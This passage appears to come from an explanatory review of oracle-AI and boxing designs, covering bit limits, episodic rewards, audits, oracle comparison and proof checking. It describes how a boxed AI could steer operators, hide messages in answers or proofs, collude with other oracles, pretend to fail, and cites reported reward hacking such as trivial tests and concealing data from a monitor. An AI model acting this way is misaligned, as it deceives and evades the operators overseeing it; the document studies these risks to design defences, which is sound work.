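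The rule is less reliable if the consequences interact. Suppose a hospital asks the AI which of two cleaners to use on its floors and, in a separate question, which of two to use in its drains. Bleach might be acceptable for the floors and a product with ammonia for the drains. If the AI chooses both, they can mix and give off a poisonous gas, even though the reviewers approved each option.

Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that two answers from a safe list may be unsafe together. In their example, the operators are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is harmless, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. If they ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5, each could supply half of a dangerous message. Why the oracles might collude depends on their incentives. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend breaking a large question into parts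 only if the operators can verify each part before they ask the next.

Reviewers could also check some combinations of answers directly. Twenty yes/no questions form 190 pairs with four possible combinations each, so checking every pair means 760 judgements, which a patient committee could manage. Checking every set of three means 9,120, and checking every complete set of answers means more than a million. Asking about unrelated matters would also help, as would using the AI for only some of a group of connected decisions and settling the others by coin toss.

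The restriction on each answer matters less as the number of answers grows. A page of 2,000 characters, which could carry up to about 9,500 bits, could also leave the box as 9,500 yes/no answers if somebody kept asking whether the next bit was a 1. Reviewers would presumably reject such questions, which are easy to recognise, but it is harder to say what they should do about a project that needs thousands of reasonable questions. *Safe AI from question-answering* asks whether people could use a box that only outputs yes or no to build an efficient autonomous agent. For instance, a program could propose one action after another and carry out those the box approved. Each reply would carry one bit, but the combined system would be acting in the world, probably too fast for anyone to review its questions.

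Operators could set a total budget of bits and stop when they have used it up. To prevent dangerous messages, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest one and keeping the total output below that. The estimate would be a guess, though probably not a hopeless one, since a bribe or a threat needs at least a few words. Steering has no such minimum, because a single bit is enough to steer operators toward a bad option if they are already considering one. Resetting the AI doesn't restart the budget, because it erases the AI's memory but not the effects of its earlier answers on the people who acted on them.

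### What the questions reveal

Questions usually carry far more information into the box than the answers carry out. A question of 200 letters and spaces can hold up to about 950 bits, while a yes/no reply holds one. When the water company asks which district to inspect first, the AI learns that the city has four districts, only one repair crew, and no good sensors on the pipes. The answer list also reveals which options the operators consider plausible.

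Such details could help an AI steer. Suppose it names the north district, and the next question offers only south, east and west. It can infer that the company followed its advice and found nothing. After a few rounds it might know how often the company follows its advice and how many failures the company will tolerate.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* casts doubt on fixing this by limiting what operators tell an oracle, because the oracle could deduce a great deal from any question. The argument uses an idealised rule for judging hypotheses, the Kolmogorov prior, which gives more weight to hypotheses that shorter computer programs can describe. Nobody can compute this prior exactly, but a superintelligence would approximate it better than people can. It could therefore draw conclusions from a question that the people asking it would never suspect, and they could not measure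 how much they had revealed.

How serious this is depends on how much an intelligent system can learn from very little data, and experts disagree about that. Yudkowsky has speculated that a very small amount of data could reveal much about how the world works, while Dileep George, a cofounder of the AI company Vicarious, has argued that gaining knowledge takes a great deal of gradual observation. The 2017 guidelines by Babcock and colleagues describe both views and conclude that existing theory can't settle the practical question.

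Keeping secrets from a boxed AI may be easier than *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests. In ordinary computer security, an attacker can study a system from outside, but researchers control everything a boxed AI learns from. They could leave out personal information about themselves, books on psychology and salesmanship, and manuals for the machine it runs on. They could also stop it from accumulating information about them between runs.

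To get a useful answer, operators have to tell the AI what the question is about. An AI asked to choose between "A" and "B" with no further details learns almost nothing about its operators, but it can only guess. To choose between two cancer drugs, it needs to know a lot of medicine, which includes a fair amount about people. Operators can at least leave out the name of the hospital, the deadline and the reason they are asking. They can also write a batch of questions before reading any answers. This prevents any answer from influencing a later question, but it also means they can't use one answer to improve the next question.

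## Why would the AI choose the right answer?

A short answer list limits what a boxed AI can say, but it gives the AI no reason to pick the right option. An AI that didn't care about cancer research might name a cure at random, and a hostile one might name the wrong cure on purpose. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong, 2017) proposed a design meant to supply a reason, which Armstrong and O'Rorke later revised. Their low-bandwidth Oracle must choose from a short list and gets a separate reward for each answer. The idea is that if nothing on the list can get the AI released, its best remaining way to earn the reward is to answer correctly.

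### Taking escape off the list

In the pessimistic model, the oracle wants only reward, and some output would lead to its release and so to the highest possible reward. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that the water company gives a reward of 1 for naming the right district, and that the oracle is 90% sure the leak is in the north. The expected reward for answering "north" is then 0.9. An output that got the oracle released would be worth 1, so it would choose that output however easy the question was. If the company removes that output from the list of allowed answers, "north" is still worth 0.9 and no other district is worth more than 0.1. The oracle then answers "north", even if it places no value on honesty.

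Operators can't find every dangerous output one by one, so Armstrong relies on limiting the length of the oracle's answers. He treats this as a cryptography problem. An operator, Alice, reads the answers, and an eavesdropper, Eve, sees everything Alice sees. The oracle knows a secret key K and gets the maximum reward if Eve learns it. The key stands for an argument that would persuade Alice to open the box, and Eve stands for Alice after she has read it.

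A key of |K| bits has 2^|K| possible values, so an oracle can't convey it by choosing from a list L with far fewer options. For example, a 20-bit key has about a million possible values, but a choice from a thousand options carries only about half the bits needed. Eve also has to be almost certain of the key, since a poor guess is no use to her.

Alice has to estimate how long K is. Armstrong thinks it could be very short if the box is badly built and easy to hack, or very long if the oracle has to convince a large group of sceptical outsiders who each hold a veto. Operators could therefore make the dangerous message longer by requiring more people to agree before anyone opens the box. Release is the only danger in the model, though. An answer that delays a cure or sends a virus to trial does harm even if the AI stays in the box, so the operators still need to find every option acceptable.

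### The reward defines the question

The list fixes which answers the oracle may give, and the reward fixes what it is trying to get right. In Armstrong's stock example, L is a list of companies, and the operators want to know whose stock will do best over the coming year. At the end of the year they rank the stocks, with 1 for the best, and pay

R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r is the rank of the stock the oracle named. The best stock earns a reward of 1, the worst earns 0, and the others are spaced evenly between them. For operators who care mainly about first place, he suggests the starker R = 1/r. With five companies, the two formulas pay:

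| Rank of the named stock | (5 − r) / 4 | 1 / r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 |

The choice of formula can change the answer. Suppose the oracle is certain that one company will finish second, and thinks another is equally likely to finish first or last. Under the first formula, naming the steady company is worth 0.75 and naming the risky one 0.5, so the oracle names the steady one. Under the second, the steady company is worth 0.5 and the risky one 0.6, so it names the risky one. Each answer is correct for its formula, but operators who picked the formula carelessly would get an answer to a question they didn't mean to ask.

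Armstrong points out that the operators needn't tell the oracle the formula. A skilled oracle could work out what they are after, so they can ask questions they can't define precisely but could judge afterwards. But the oracle then aims at whatever the judges will reward. If famous laboratories easily impress the judges, the oracle has an incentive to name one.

His research-funding example is a question of this kind. The operators ask the oracle which project on a list of a thousand is most likely to succeed. They fund the project it names and, for comparison, another chosen at random. They reward the oracle if its choice does better in their judgement, which can be entirely subjective.

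This gives the oracle the same incentive on average as the stock reward, but the operators fund two projects instead of a thousand. If the named project would rank r-th of all the projects on the list, then |L| − r of the other |L| − 1 projects are worse. Its chance of beating a randomly chosen other project is therefore (|L| − r)/(|L| − 1), which is the stock formula. This assumes that naming a project does not change how it ranks. The assumption would fail if the judges knew which project the oracle had chosen and judged it leniently, so it would help to hide the choice from them.

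### Answers that come true because the AI gave them

Since the reward comes after people have read the answer, the oracle can also earn it by changing events. This is why Armstrong and O'Rorke prefer questions that are top answer preserving, a condition they define precisely. Write ∅ for the case in which the oracle gives no answer, and E(R(o) | ∅) for the average reward that option o would earn in that case. Write E(R(o) | o) for the average reward that option o earns if the oracle actually gives it as its answer. The question is top answer preserving if the same option comes first on both measures:

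argmax E(R(o) | ∅) = argmax E(R(o) | o), with o ranging over L

Here "argmax" means the option with the highest value. The left side is the answer the operators want, and the right side is the answer a reward-seeking oracle gives.

Armstrong built a small simulation in which the two can differ. A simple neural network is given 14 companies, drawn at random from 26 named A to Z, and has to pick the most profitable. Company A makes an average profit of 23, B 22, C 21, and so on down to −2 for Z. In one version, the network's answer affects the profits. Naming A, C, E or any other company in that alternating sequence raises its profit by 10, and naming any of the rest lowers its profit by 10.

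Suppose B and C are on the list and A is not. B would normally come out ahead, but naming B cuts its expected profit to 12, so C or another company overtakes it and the answer is wrong. Naming C raises its expected profit to 31 and makes the answer right. An oracle rewarded for accuracy therefore scores best by naming C, although the operators wanted to hear B. Even company I, which normally makes about 15, would have an expected profit of 25 if the oracle named it and would usually beat B. The operators can't tell from the oracle's accuracy whether it predicted these results or caused them.

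### Settling each reward before the next question

The design also fails if one reward covers several answers. Armstrong and O'Rorke give the example of two oracles that each supply 5 bits of a 10-bit answer. If the operators can only judge the complete answer, both oracles are still waiting for their reward when the operators read it. A 10-bit message that led to their release would bring both more reward than an honest answer, so each has a reason to supply its half of that message.

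The two oracles can do this without communicating. As Armstrong explains, the second would complete the message if it suspected that only a few bits were missing, and the first, expecting this, would leave only a few bits for it to add.

If the operators check and reward the first answer before asking the second question, the first oracle has nothing to gain from a later release, and the second can't fit a dangerous message into 5 bits. Armstrong illustrates this with a prize behind one of a hundred doors and traps behind the rest. If one oracle gives the first digit of the door's number and another gives the second, Alice can't test either digit by itself. But if there are ten doors with ten more behind each, and a sign behind the correct first door confirms her choice, she can reward the first answer before she needs the second.

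Under this rule, a scientist who needs three years to test a cure would have to wait three years before asking the next question. Such delays might tempt operators to let episodes overlap. An investor who asked a yes/no question every week and rewarded the oracle for each answer a year later would always have about 52 answers awaiting a reward. Together these carry up to 52 bits, and every run of the oracle still awaiting its reward would benefit from a release. The risk of collusion therefore depends on the total number of bits in all the answers that the operators have read but not yet rewarded, which can be much larger than the number in any one answer.

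### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the counterfactual Oracle, puts no limit on the length of the answer. Occasionally a random event erases the answer before anyone reads it, and the oracle can earn a reward only in those cases. An automatic system records what happens and scores the erased forecast, for example by −(F − o)², where o is the forecast and F the true value. The oracle does best by forecasting what F would be on average if nobody read its answer. Persuasive messages and self-fulfilling forecasts can't increase its reward, because either nobody reads the answer or the reward is already zero and the episode is over. However, the operators learn only what would have happened without the forecast. When Armstrong trained such an oracle on company profits, its errors on erased forecasts fell, but its errors on published ones never dropped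 below a certain level. The operators must also define the question precisely enough for a machine to score the answer, and they must not ask again after an erasure. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a later version, in which the oracle plans as if people always saw a blank screen, and repeats a warning that its answers become harder to interpret if those people would then consult a second oracle. They might well have one. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* that building one oracle would suggest that more than one could exist.

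### Can training make an AI care about only one episode?

Both designs assume that the AI cares only about the current episode. In *Oracle paper*, a forum discussion of the two designs, a commenter objected that this just assumes the AI "will play nice", and that the designs would not hinder many dangerous oracles at all. Armstrong replied that people give the oracle its goal, so in theory they can make that goal episodic, and can train the oracle one episode at a time if it needs training. This is a fair answer for a machine whose goal somebody writes down, but developers of current AI systems mostly adjust a neural network until it earns high reward, and they can't simply read off what goal, if any, the network has ended up with.

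*Non-myopia stories* uses the term "episodic myopia" for caring only about the current training episode. It gives the usual reason to expect this: training does not reward an AI for outcomes outside the episode. That reason is weaker than it sounds, because training may not punish longer-term goals either. An AI that wanted influence in ten years might answer every question correctly today so that people kept using it. It would then earn as much reward as an AI that cared only about the current question.

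The most direct experiments on short-horizon training are in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour led to a reward, ordinarily including early actions that are rewarded only later. Under MONA's method, each action earns only its own immediate reward plus the approval of an overseer, who must judge how useful the action looks for the future before seeing how things turn out. The paper proves that an AI trained this way has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but not later rewards.

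They then compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. In another, the model rewrote a loan application and then decided whether to approve it, while a monitor checked the rewritten text for mentions of the applicant's nationality. Under ordinary training, it learned to hide the nationality in the text and use it in the decision. In the third, a simple simulated agent learned to block a camera so it could score twice for one task. Farquhar and colleagues report that their method prevented all three tricks without the overseer having to detect them.

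The loan experiment resembles the problem of the two colluding oracles, because the first step carries a hidden message that increases the reward only in the second. Rewarding the steps separately removed the reason to send it. This is decent evidence for the low-bandwidth Oracle's rule that each answer should have its own reward, though the language-model tests had only two steps and used Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model.

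The experiments offer much less support for the standard example, where the reward depends on what happens during the year after the answer. Farquhar and colleagues found that the tricks could return when approval depended on outcomes. They also say that the method can't stop a single action from earning a high reward it doesn't deserve, such as an answer that flatters the person judging it. A self-fulfilling answer is also a single action of this kind. They claim only that this part of the training gives the AI no incentive to make long-term plans, not that the AI won't have any.

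Even if an AI cares only about its episode, the operators may be wrong about where the episode ends. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* uses the term "incentivized episode" for the period that training actually gives an AI reason to care about, which may differ from what people call an episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests defining an episode as all the actions that share a reward, even if they belong to different conversations. Suppose the water company resets its oracle after every question, but retrains it at the end of the year according to the total amount of water saved. All the answers given that year then share a reward and form a single episode, even if the company considers each question a separate one.

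Redwood Research also describes other goals that would produce good behaviour in training, such as wanting to keep influencing how the AI behaves after training. An AI with this goal would give up reward now if that helped it stay in use. Developers could look for an AI that wants only its current reward by offering it real control of its own training inside an isolated container and seeing whether it awards itself the maximum. An AI that wanted lasting influence might decline. Developers who trained away the behaviour they caught this way could therefore end up with an AI whose goals were harder to notice.

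A commenter on *Oracle paper* raised a stranger possibility that doesn't require the AI to care about later episodes. An oracle might reason that if it sends a message meant to free all oracles, similar oracles before it probably did the same. One of them may then already be free and about to release the others, which would give this oracle the maximum reward before its episode ends. The message would be evidence of a coming release, though not its cause. It is uncertain whether a superintelligence would consider this a good reason to send the message.

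If the assumption of episodic reward fails, the low-bandwidth Oracle loses much of its protection. An AI with longer-term goals could send part of a message in each answer or choose wrong answers that helped it later. The operators would then have to go back to limiting the total number of bits and making every combination of answers acceptable.

### A predictor with no stake in its answers

Another approach is to build a question-answering system with no goals at all, instead of limiting its goals to one episode. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his nonprofit, LawZero, propose such a system, which they call Scientist AI. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the system has no freedom to choose its output, because it only reports its best estimate of a probability. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the system receives the statement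 that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a training method that first converts ordinary text into records of who said what. A plea to be set free, for example, enters the data as the fact that a certain person wrote it. The system is meant to explain such facts rather than imitate them. Its training target is the probability that a statement is true, given the data and some starting assumptions.

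The central requirement is that training be "consequence-invariant", meaning that nothing in it may depend on what happens in the world because of the system's answers. LawZero illustrates why with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also has to predict the result. He can make sure he is right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. Any predictor whose reward depends on events it can influence has the same incentive. Armstrong's stock reward breaks this rule, because the final ranking may depend on the answer. The counterfactual Oracle comes much closer to meeting it, and Bengio and colleagues say they took inspiration from a similar idea.

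An answer can be self-fulfilling. Suppose that publishing a 5% chance of a bank run would keep customers calm, while publishing a 90% chance would send them all to withdraw their money. Either forecast could then prove accurate. One way to deal with this is to have the predictor only estimate what would happen after each forecast, while a separate program chooses which to publish by explicit rules. The choice still influences what happens, but people can see where it is made, inspect the rules and argue about them.

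The same program checks each answer before releasing it. It uses the predictor to estimate how much more likely some specified harm would be if it gave the answer than if it gave none, and withholds the answer if the difference is too large. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, and a 30% chance that telling the user this would lead to harm, so the program withholds the prediction.

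This check relies on the predictor it is supposed to guard against. A predictor that consistently underestimated harm could approve its own dangerous answers. Bengio and colleagues give an upper limit on how likely training is to produce such a predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, before training favours some over others. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training made dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the chance of getting one would be at most one in a million. These numbers are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a disaster would need many coordinated errors or very large ones, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards those errors.

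The argument seems most useful against slow steering through many answers, where a limit on bits protects least. It is less useful for a single question, such as which of two cures to test first, because one ordinary mistake could waste three years, and Bengio and colleagues' limit does not cover honest mistakes. It also doesn't cover people who misuse accurate answers. And if a company tried several versions of the predictor and kept the one whose advice made the most money, it could be selecting for influence on the world without noticing, which Bengio and colleagues forbid.

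A system trained only to predict might still accidentally develop its own goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a system would have to keep making coordinated errors, which training would tend to punish and never specifically reward. They also plan to have the system write out the intermediate claims behind an answer in plain language and assign a probability to each, so that an auditor could find hidden planning. They concede that words may not capture everything the system represents internally, so this problem remains partly open.

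*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* makes two other objections. One is that an honest answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might be a series of steps that includes building an AI that acts in the world by itself. A short list of allowed answers avoids this problem. The operators could ask for the probability that each of two cures works, and have a small program print only the name of the cure more likely to work. This would also reduce the output from a probability to one bit, as long as the program always printed a name.

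The other objection is that an AI can't learn what causes what without experimenting. A commenter replied that it could learn a lot by making simple assumptions, such as that causes generally come before their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The critic answered that the result would only be an index of human knowledge. Such an index might be enough for some safe questions, because people can run the experiments themselves and add the results to the data, but the system would be much less useful on questions nobody has researched yet.

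Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast, reports further doubts about whether the method would work as well in practice as in theory, and whether it could be ready in time to matter, given the speed and expense of progress on other AI systems. Bengio thinks it need not cost more and that people could build it in stages. He also believes it could be turned into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, which would answer the complaint that customers want AIs that do things. Safe questions don't require an agent, so using the method for them doesn't depend on his being right about that.

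## How can people check the answers without trusting the AI?

Yampolskiy's definition of a safe question requires that people could find the answer without the AI. Checking the AI's answer is sometimes much easier than finding one without it.

Factoring a number, which means finding the primes that multiply to make it, can be much harder than checking the answer. To factor 8,633 by hand, someone might try one prime after another until they reach 89, which divides it. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes only one multiplication. The gap grows with larger numbers. If a 40-digit number is the product of two 20-digit primes, trying every possible divisor could take up to 10^20 divisions, or about 3,000 years at a billion a second. Multiplying the two primes takes about 400 single-digit multiplications, which a patient person could do in an afternoon. Mathematicians have much faster ways to factor,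 but even those are far too slow for numbers of many hundreds of digits, while multiplication stays easy.

The choice between two cancer cures is at the other extreme. The scientist can check the answer "A works" only by testing A for three years, which is how he would have found out without the AI.

The definition is a poor guide to how easily people can check an answer. It excludes factoring a thousand-digit number because people couldn't do that unaided, even though a laptop could check the answer instantly. The cancer question meets the definition, but the scientist would need three years to discover a lie.

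### Many options and quick tests

Operators seem to face a dilemma. If an answer is easy to check, the question may have been easy to answer without the AI, so the AI saves them little work. If checking is slow, they have to act on the answer before they know whether it is right.

The dilemma is weakest when there are many options and each one is quick to test. Suppose a company has lost a contract in an archive of 1,000 boxes, and searching a box takes an hour. The table compares this case with the cancer cures and the water company's leak. As in the earlier calculation, exactly one option is right and people ask the AI only once.

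| Question | Options | One test | Average search without the AI | Right answer saves | Wrong answer costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which cure works? | 2 | 3 years | 4.5 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| Which district has the leak? | 4 | 1 week | 2.5 weeks | 1.5 weeks | 0.5 weeks |
| Which box holds the contract? | 1,000 | 1 hour | 500.5 hours | 499.5 hours | 0.5 hours |

As with the cures, a longer list increases the time a right answer saves but not the time a wrong one wastes. In the archive, even an AI that named the right box only 1% of the time would save 4.5 hours on average. A hostile AI could waste only half an hour, so the company hardly needs to trust the AI.

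Many useful questions resemble the archive more than the cancer trial. A programmer may spend days looking for the faulty line in a program and a minute confirming it. A doctor may be able to confirm a rare disease with one blood test, once somebody has thought of it. Finding an integral can take ingenuity, but any good student can check one by differentiating it. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, treat the programs that do such calculations as primitive oracles for mathematics. They warn that a larger AI able to exploit flaws in one of these programs might give answers that are hard to verify and use them to carry out plans its users don't notice.

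These quick tests only confirm positive answers. If the AI says the contract is in none of the boxes, somebody has to search all 1,000 to be sure.

### Why a hidden signal costs an error

When a question has exactly one right answer, an honest AI has no choice about what to say. If the operators also fix the timing and format of replies, an AI can send a hidden signal only by giving a wrong answer.

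If a question has several right answers, the AI can send information through its choice of which one to give. There are 135 primes between 1,000 and 2,000, so an AI asked to name one of them can send about 7 bits and still answer correctly. If it is asked for the smallest prime above 1,000, the only right answer is 1,009, so it can't send anything without making a mistake. Even "Name a prime factor of 8,633" lets the AI send one bit, because 89 and 97 are both correct, but the operators could prevent this by asking for the smaller one.

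Limiting the number of errors therefore limits hidden messages. If an AI answers 100 yes/no questions with at most one mistake, there are only 101 possible patterns: no mistake, or a mistake in one of 100 places. The AI can therefore send at most 6.7 bits instead of 100. With up to ten mistakes, the limit rises to about 44 bits. The code described earlier, which sends 7 bits in 127 answers, is as efficient as any code can be with at most one mistake, because there are exactly 128 possible patterns, enough for 7 bits and no more.

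An AI that chooses its answers to steer the operators will get some of them wrong, as long as its answer doesn't change which option is right. The operators then only have to look for wrong answers.

### Random audits

If checking every answer takes too long, the operators can audit a random sample by working out those answers without the AI and comparing the results with what it said. They should choose which answers to audit only after the AI has given them, using dice or some other source the AI can't predict. Otherwise the AI could work out which answers nobody will check and lie only in those.

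Suppose each answer has a one-in-five chance of an audit, and that audits always find the truth. One deliberate error then escapes with probability 0.8, and ten all escape with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. This original calculation extends to other rates:

| Share audited | 1 error escapes | 3 errors all escape | 10 errors all escape | 20 errors all escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 60% | 36% |
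| 20% | 80% | 51% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

Audits work well against slow steering through many small lies and against hidden messages, which usually take several errors. To send the 21 characters of "Look under the server" with the efficient code, an AI would need 15 blocks of 127 answers and would make about 15 errors. If a fifth of the answers are audited, the chance of missing all 15 errors is about 3.5%.

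Random audits work badly against a single decisive lie. If the operators audit one answer in five, they miss the lie four times out of five, and to catch it with 99% probability they would have to audit 99% of the answers. They could instead always check the answers that matter most and audit the rest at random. But this only helps if they can finish the check before they act, so the dilemma returns for those questions.

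Delay weakens audits in the same way. If a fifth of the answers were audited, an AI that always lied would get away with four lies on average before an audit caught one. If each audit took three years, the AI could tell many more lies before that audit finished.

Auditors also make mistakes. Suppose they get 5% of yes/no questions wrong, independently of the AI. This barely reduces their chance of catching a lying AI, since the probability that ten wrong answers all go undetected rises only from 11% to 12%. False alarms are a bigger problem. If the operators audit 20 answers from a perfectly honest AI, there is a 64% chance that the auditors will disagree with it at least once. The operators can't shut down the AI at every disagreement, so they need a second, more careful audit to find out who was wrong.

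Assuming independence also overstates how reliable audits are. A clever AI would lie on the questions where people are likely to make the same mistake. An audit of such a question would confirm the lie, and the operators would then trust the AI more.

### What a good record proves

If auditors find no errors in 300 randomly chosen answers, the operators can be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below 1%. If the rate were 1% or more, 300 randomly chosen answers would all be correct less than 5% of the time. Factories test light bulbs this way, and the method is sound for measuring accidental mistakes.

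A factory can rely on testing a sample of its light bulbs because a bulb doesn't choose when to fail. An AI could answer 300 questions correctly and lie on the next one because that was the first time lying served its goals. The statistics cover the set of answers the operators sampled from, and they apply to a later answer only if the AI treats the later question the same way. This is least likely when the later question has much higher stakes.

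Operators could try to hide which question they care about by mixing it with 19 similar ones that they have already answered, and resetting the AI between questions. If the AI couldn't tell which one was real and lied on one at random, they would catch it 19 times out of 20. This would require 19 solved questions that looked just as important as the real one, and there may not be that many for a question like "Which of these two drugs should we test in patients?"

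### Comparing several oracles

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested building several oracles with slightly different code and information. A simple mechanism would compare their answers and show them to people only if they all agreed. He presented this as a way to slightly reduce the risk of manipulation.

Asking several oracles the same question helps less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose that three oracles each get 10% of yes/no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, they agree on 73% of questions and are all wrong on 0.1%, so when they agree they are wrong about 0.14% of the time. Now suppose that half of each oracle's errors have a shared cause, such as a false claim in a textbook that all three learned from. The oracles then agree more often, but when they agree they are wrong about 6% of the time, more than forty times as often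 as before. The operators can't easily tell which situation they are in, because they see only that the oracles agree.

Oracles may also agree on a lie. This is easiest with yes/no questions, because there is only one wrong answer. If every oracle wants to mislead the operators, they will all give it without communicating or planning. With ten options, two oracles that picked at random among the nine wrong answers would match only one time in nine, and three would match one time in 81. A longer list therefore makes comparison more effective against lies, though it lets out more bits. The protection disappears if one wrong answer is obviously the most harmful, since every hostile oracle might choose it.

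Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that people can readily prevent this sort of collusion. He says it is harder when the participants are numerous, have different histories and objectives, can't communicate freely, make decisions once instead of repeatedly, and don't know the wider situation. It is also harder when a single participant can spoil the plan by refusing to join. He recommends having some AIs propose answers while a varied group of critics competes to find faults in them.

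Bostrom's comparison meets some of these conditions. A false answer is accepted only if every oracle gives it, and resetting the oracles after each question makes each decision a one-time choice. But oracles that differ only slightly in code and information have similar histories, which Drexler says make collusion easier. Drexler argues from elementary game theory and offers no experiment showing that his argument holds for superintelligent systems. It seems more convincing for AIs that different teams built for different purposes than for three versions of one model.

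If people see nothing when the oracles disagree, any one oracle can also cause silence by answering differently from the others, so silence again counts as an option on the list.

### Proofs that only a program reads

People would normally check an answer by asking for the reasons behind it. Asking a boxed AI for its reasons would undo the restriction, because the AI would be writing free text again. In mathematics, a program, rather than a person, can check the reasons.

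A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which follows by a fixed rule from earlier steps or from the starting assumptions, called axioms. A program can check each step. As *Provably safe systems* (2023) points out, the result of the check doesn't depend on whether the AI that produced the proof is aligned, meaning that it shares people's goals. Sarma and Hay note that formal proofs are often harder for people to write than ordinary mathematics, because every step has to be traced back to the axioms, but a capable AI could take on that work.

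The impossibility proof by Alfonseca and colleagues shows that no program can check every program for harm. It doesn't apply to a proof checker, which always finishes because it only has to go through the steps it receives. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that some mathematical statements can be neither proved nor disproved in a given system, isn't an obstacle either. An AI may fail to find a proof of such a statement, but the checker only has to check the proofs it is given.

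The checker could still contain a bug. In a discussion of Christiano's proposal, described below, one commenter estimated that very good code has about one error per 10,000 lines. At that rate, a 1,000-line checker would have roughly a 10% chance of having one. The error might be harmless, but a hostile AI would have a strong reason to look for it.

A valid proof can also carry a hidden message. An AI could put a pointless step, such as adding zero to a number, in some places and not in others. Twenty places where it could add or omit such a step would carry 20 bits. Ten variable names chosen freely from 26 letters would add another 47. Checking the proof's validity wouldn't reveal the message, because every line would be correct. Comparing two oracles wouldn't help, since honest oracles could easily find different proofs of the same theorem.

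The simplest solution, described in *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, is for the checker to destroy the proof and report only whether it was valid. If it was, people learn from a single bit of output that the theorem is true. The AI can't make the checker approve a false theorem. This solution suits people who only need a verdict, such as engineers who have written a control program and want to know whether it can ever open two particular valves at once. It is much less useful to people who want the AI to design the program.

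### Leaving the AI no choice of proof

Paul Christiano's *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010) proposes a way to get a whole proof out of the box without letting the AI choose which one. It imagines a genie that hates people but wants above all to avoid destruction. The genie speaks through a filter that checks whether it has supplied a valid proof and, after exactly ten minutes, reports only yes or no. If the filter reports yes, the operators free the genie into a world where it can do no harm. Otherwise, they destroy it. They use a new genie for each further question.

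The operators start by asking for a proof one symbol long, then two symbols, and so on until a genie succeeds. Suppose this happens at four symbols, each of which is 0 or 1. They then ask for a four-symbol proof that begins with 0. If the filter returns yes, they ask for one that begins with 00. If it now returns no, the proof must begin with 01, and they continue with 010. At the end they have the shortest proof that the genies could find, or the alphabetically first one if several are equally short, so no genie chose which proof they received.

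This takes about two questions for each bit of the proof, so it is impractical for long proofs. Christiano also described a faster version. The operators find the proof's length by repeatedly halving the range of possibilities, which takes about 40 questions for a proof a trillion bits long. They then add random conditions, each of which rules out about half of all possible proofs. If 1,024 acceptable proofs exist, ten conditions leave about one. Finding the right number of conditions takes up to 40 more questions, for a total of about 80. The last genie may then hand over its full proof, because it can find only one that meets all the conditions.

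Another commenter, jimrandomh, explained that the aim was to remove "all degrees of freedom besides correctness". The solution itself could still be harmful. If almost every cancer cure that met the operators' conditions also wiped out humanity, as in Christiano's example, the method would probably produce one that did.

Although a genie can't make the filter report a proof that the genie doesn't have, it can hide one that it does. Suppose the shortest proof is 900 symbols long, and the shortest one containing a dangerous message is 950. If the 50 genies asked for proofs of 900 to 949 symbols all pretend to fail, the search continues until it reaches the dangerous proof.

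Christiano argued that this would not happen, because each of the 50 would be giving up its life and getting nothing in return. Yudkowsky replied that the genies could coordinate without communicating, because each could predict what others in the same position would do. Another commenter suggested that similar AIs might arrive at the same malicious answer. Christiano maintained that a genie that cared most about its own release would still be honest, but he conceded that he couldn't prove how a rational agent would behave. For example, an AI might decline its reward because it feared it was in a simulation and the real reward would go to an AI that declined.

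He later added a note to the post, "This scheme doesn't work at all", and confirmed to another commenter that he had changed his mind. The scheme relies on the same assumption as the low-bandwidth Oracle, that each AI cares only about its own reward.

### Checking a "no"

The weak point in Christiano's method is that only a "yes" comes with a proof. A "no" may mean that no proof exists, that the AI couldn't find one, or that it refused to supply one. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* suggests making the AI prove its "no" answers too, using what computer scientists call interactive proofs.

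In an interactive proof, a checker asks a series of random questions that only someone with a true claim could keep answering correctly. Suppose a friend claims that two brands of cola taste different. You secretly toss a coin to choose which one to pour, then ask your friend which it is. If your friend can't tell them apart, the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. So 20 correct answers would convince you that the colas taste different, even if you hadn't tasted them.

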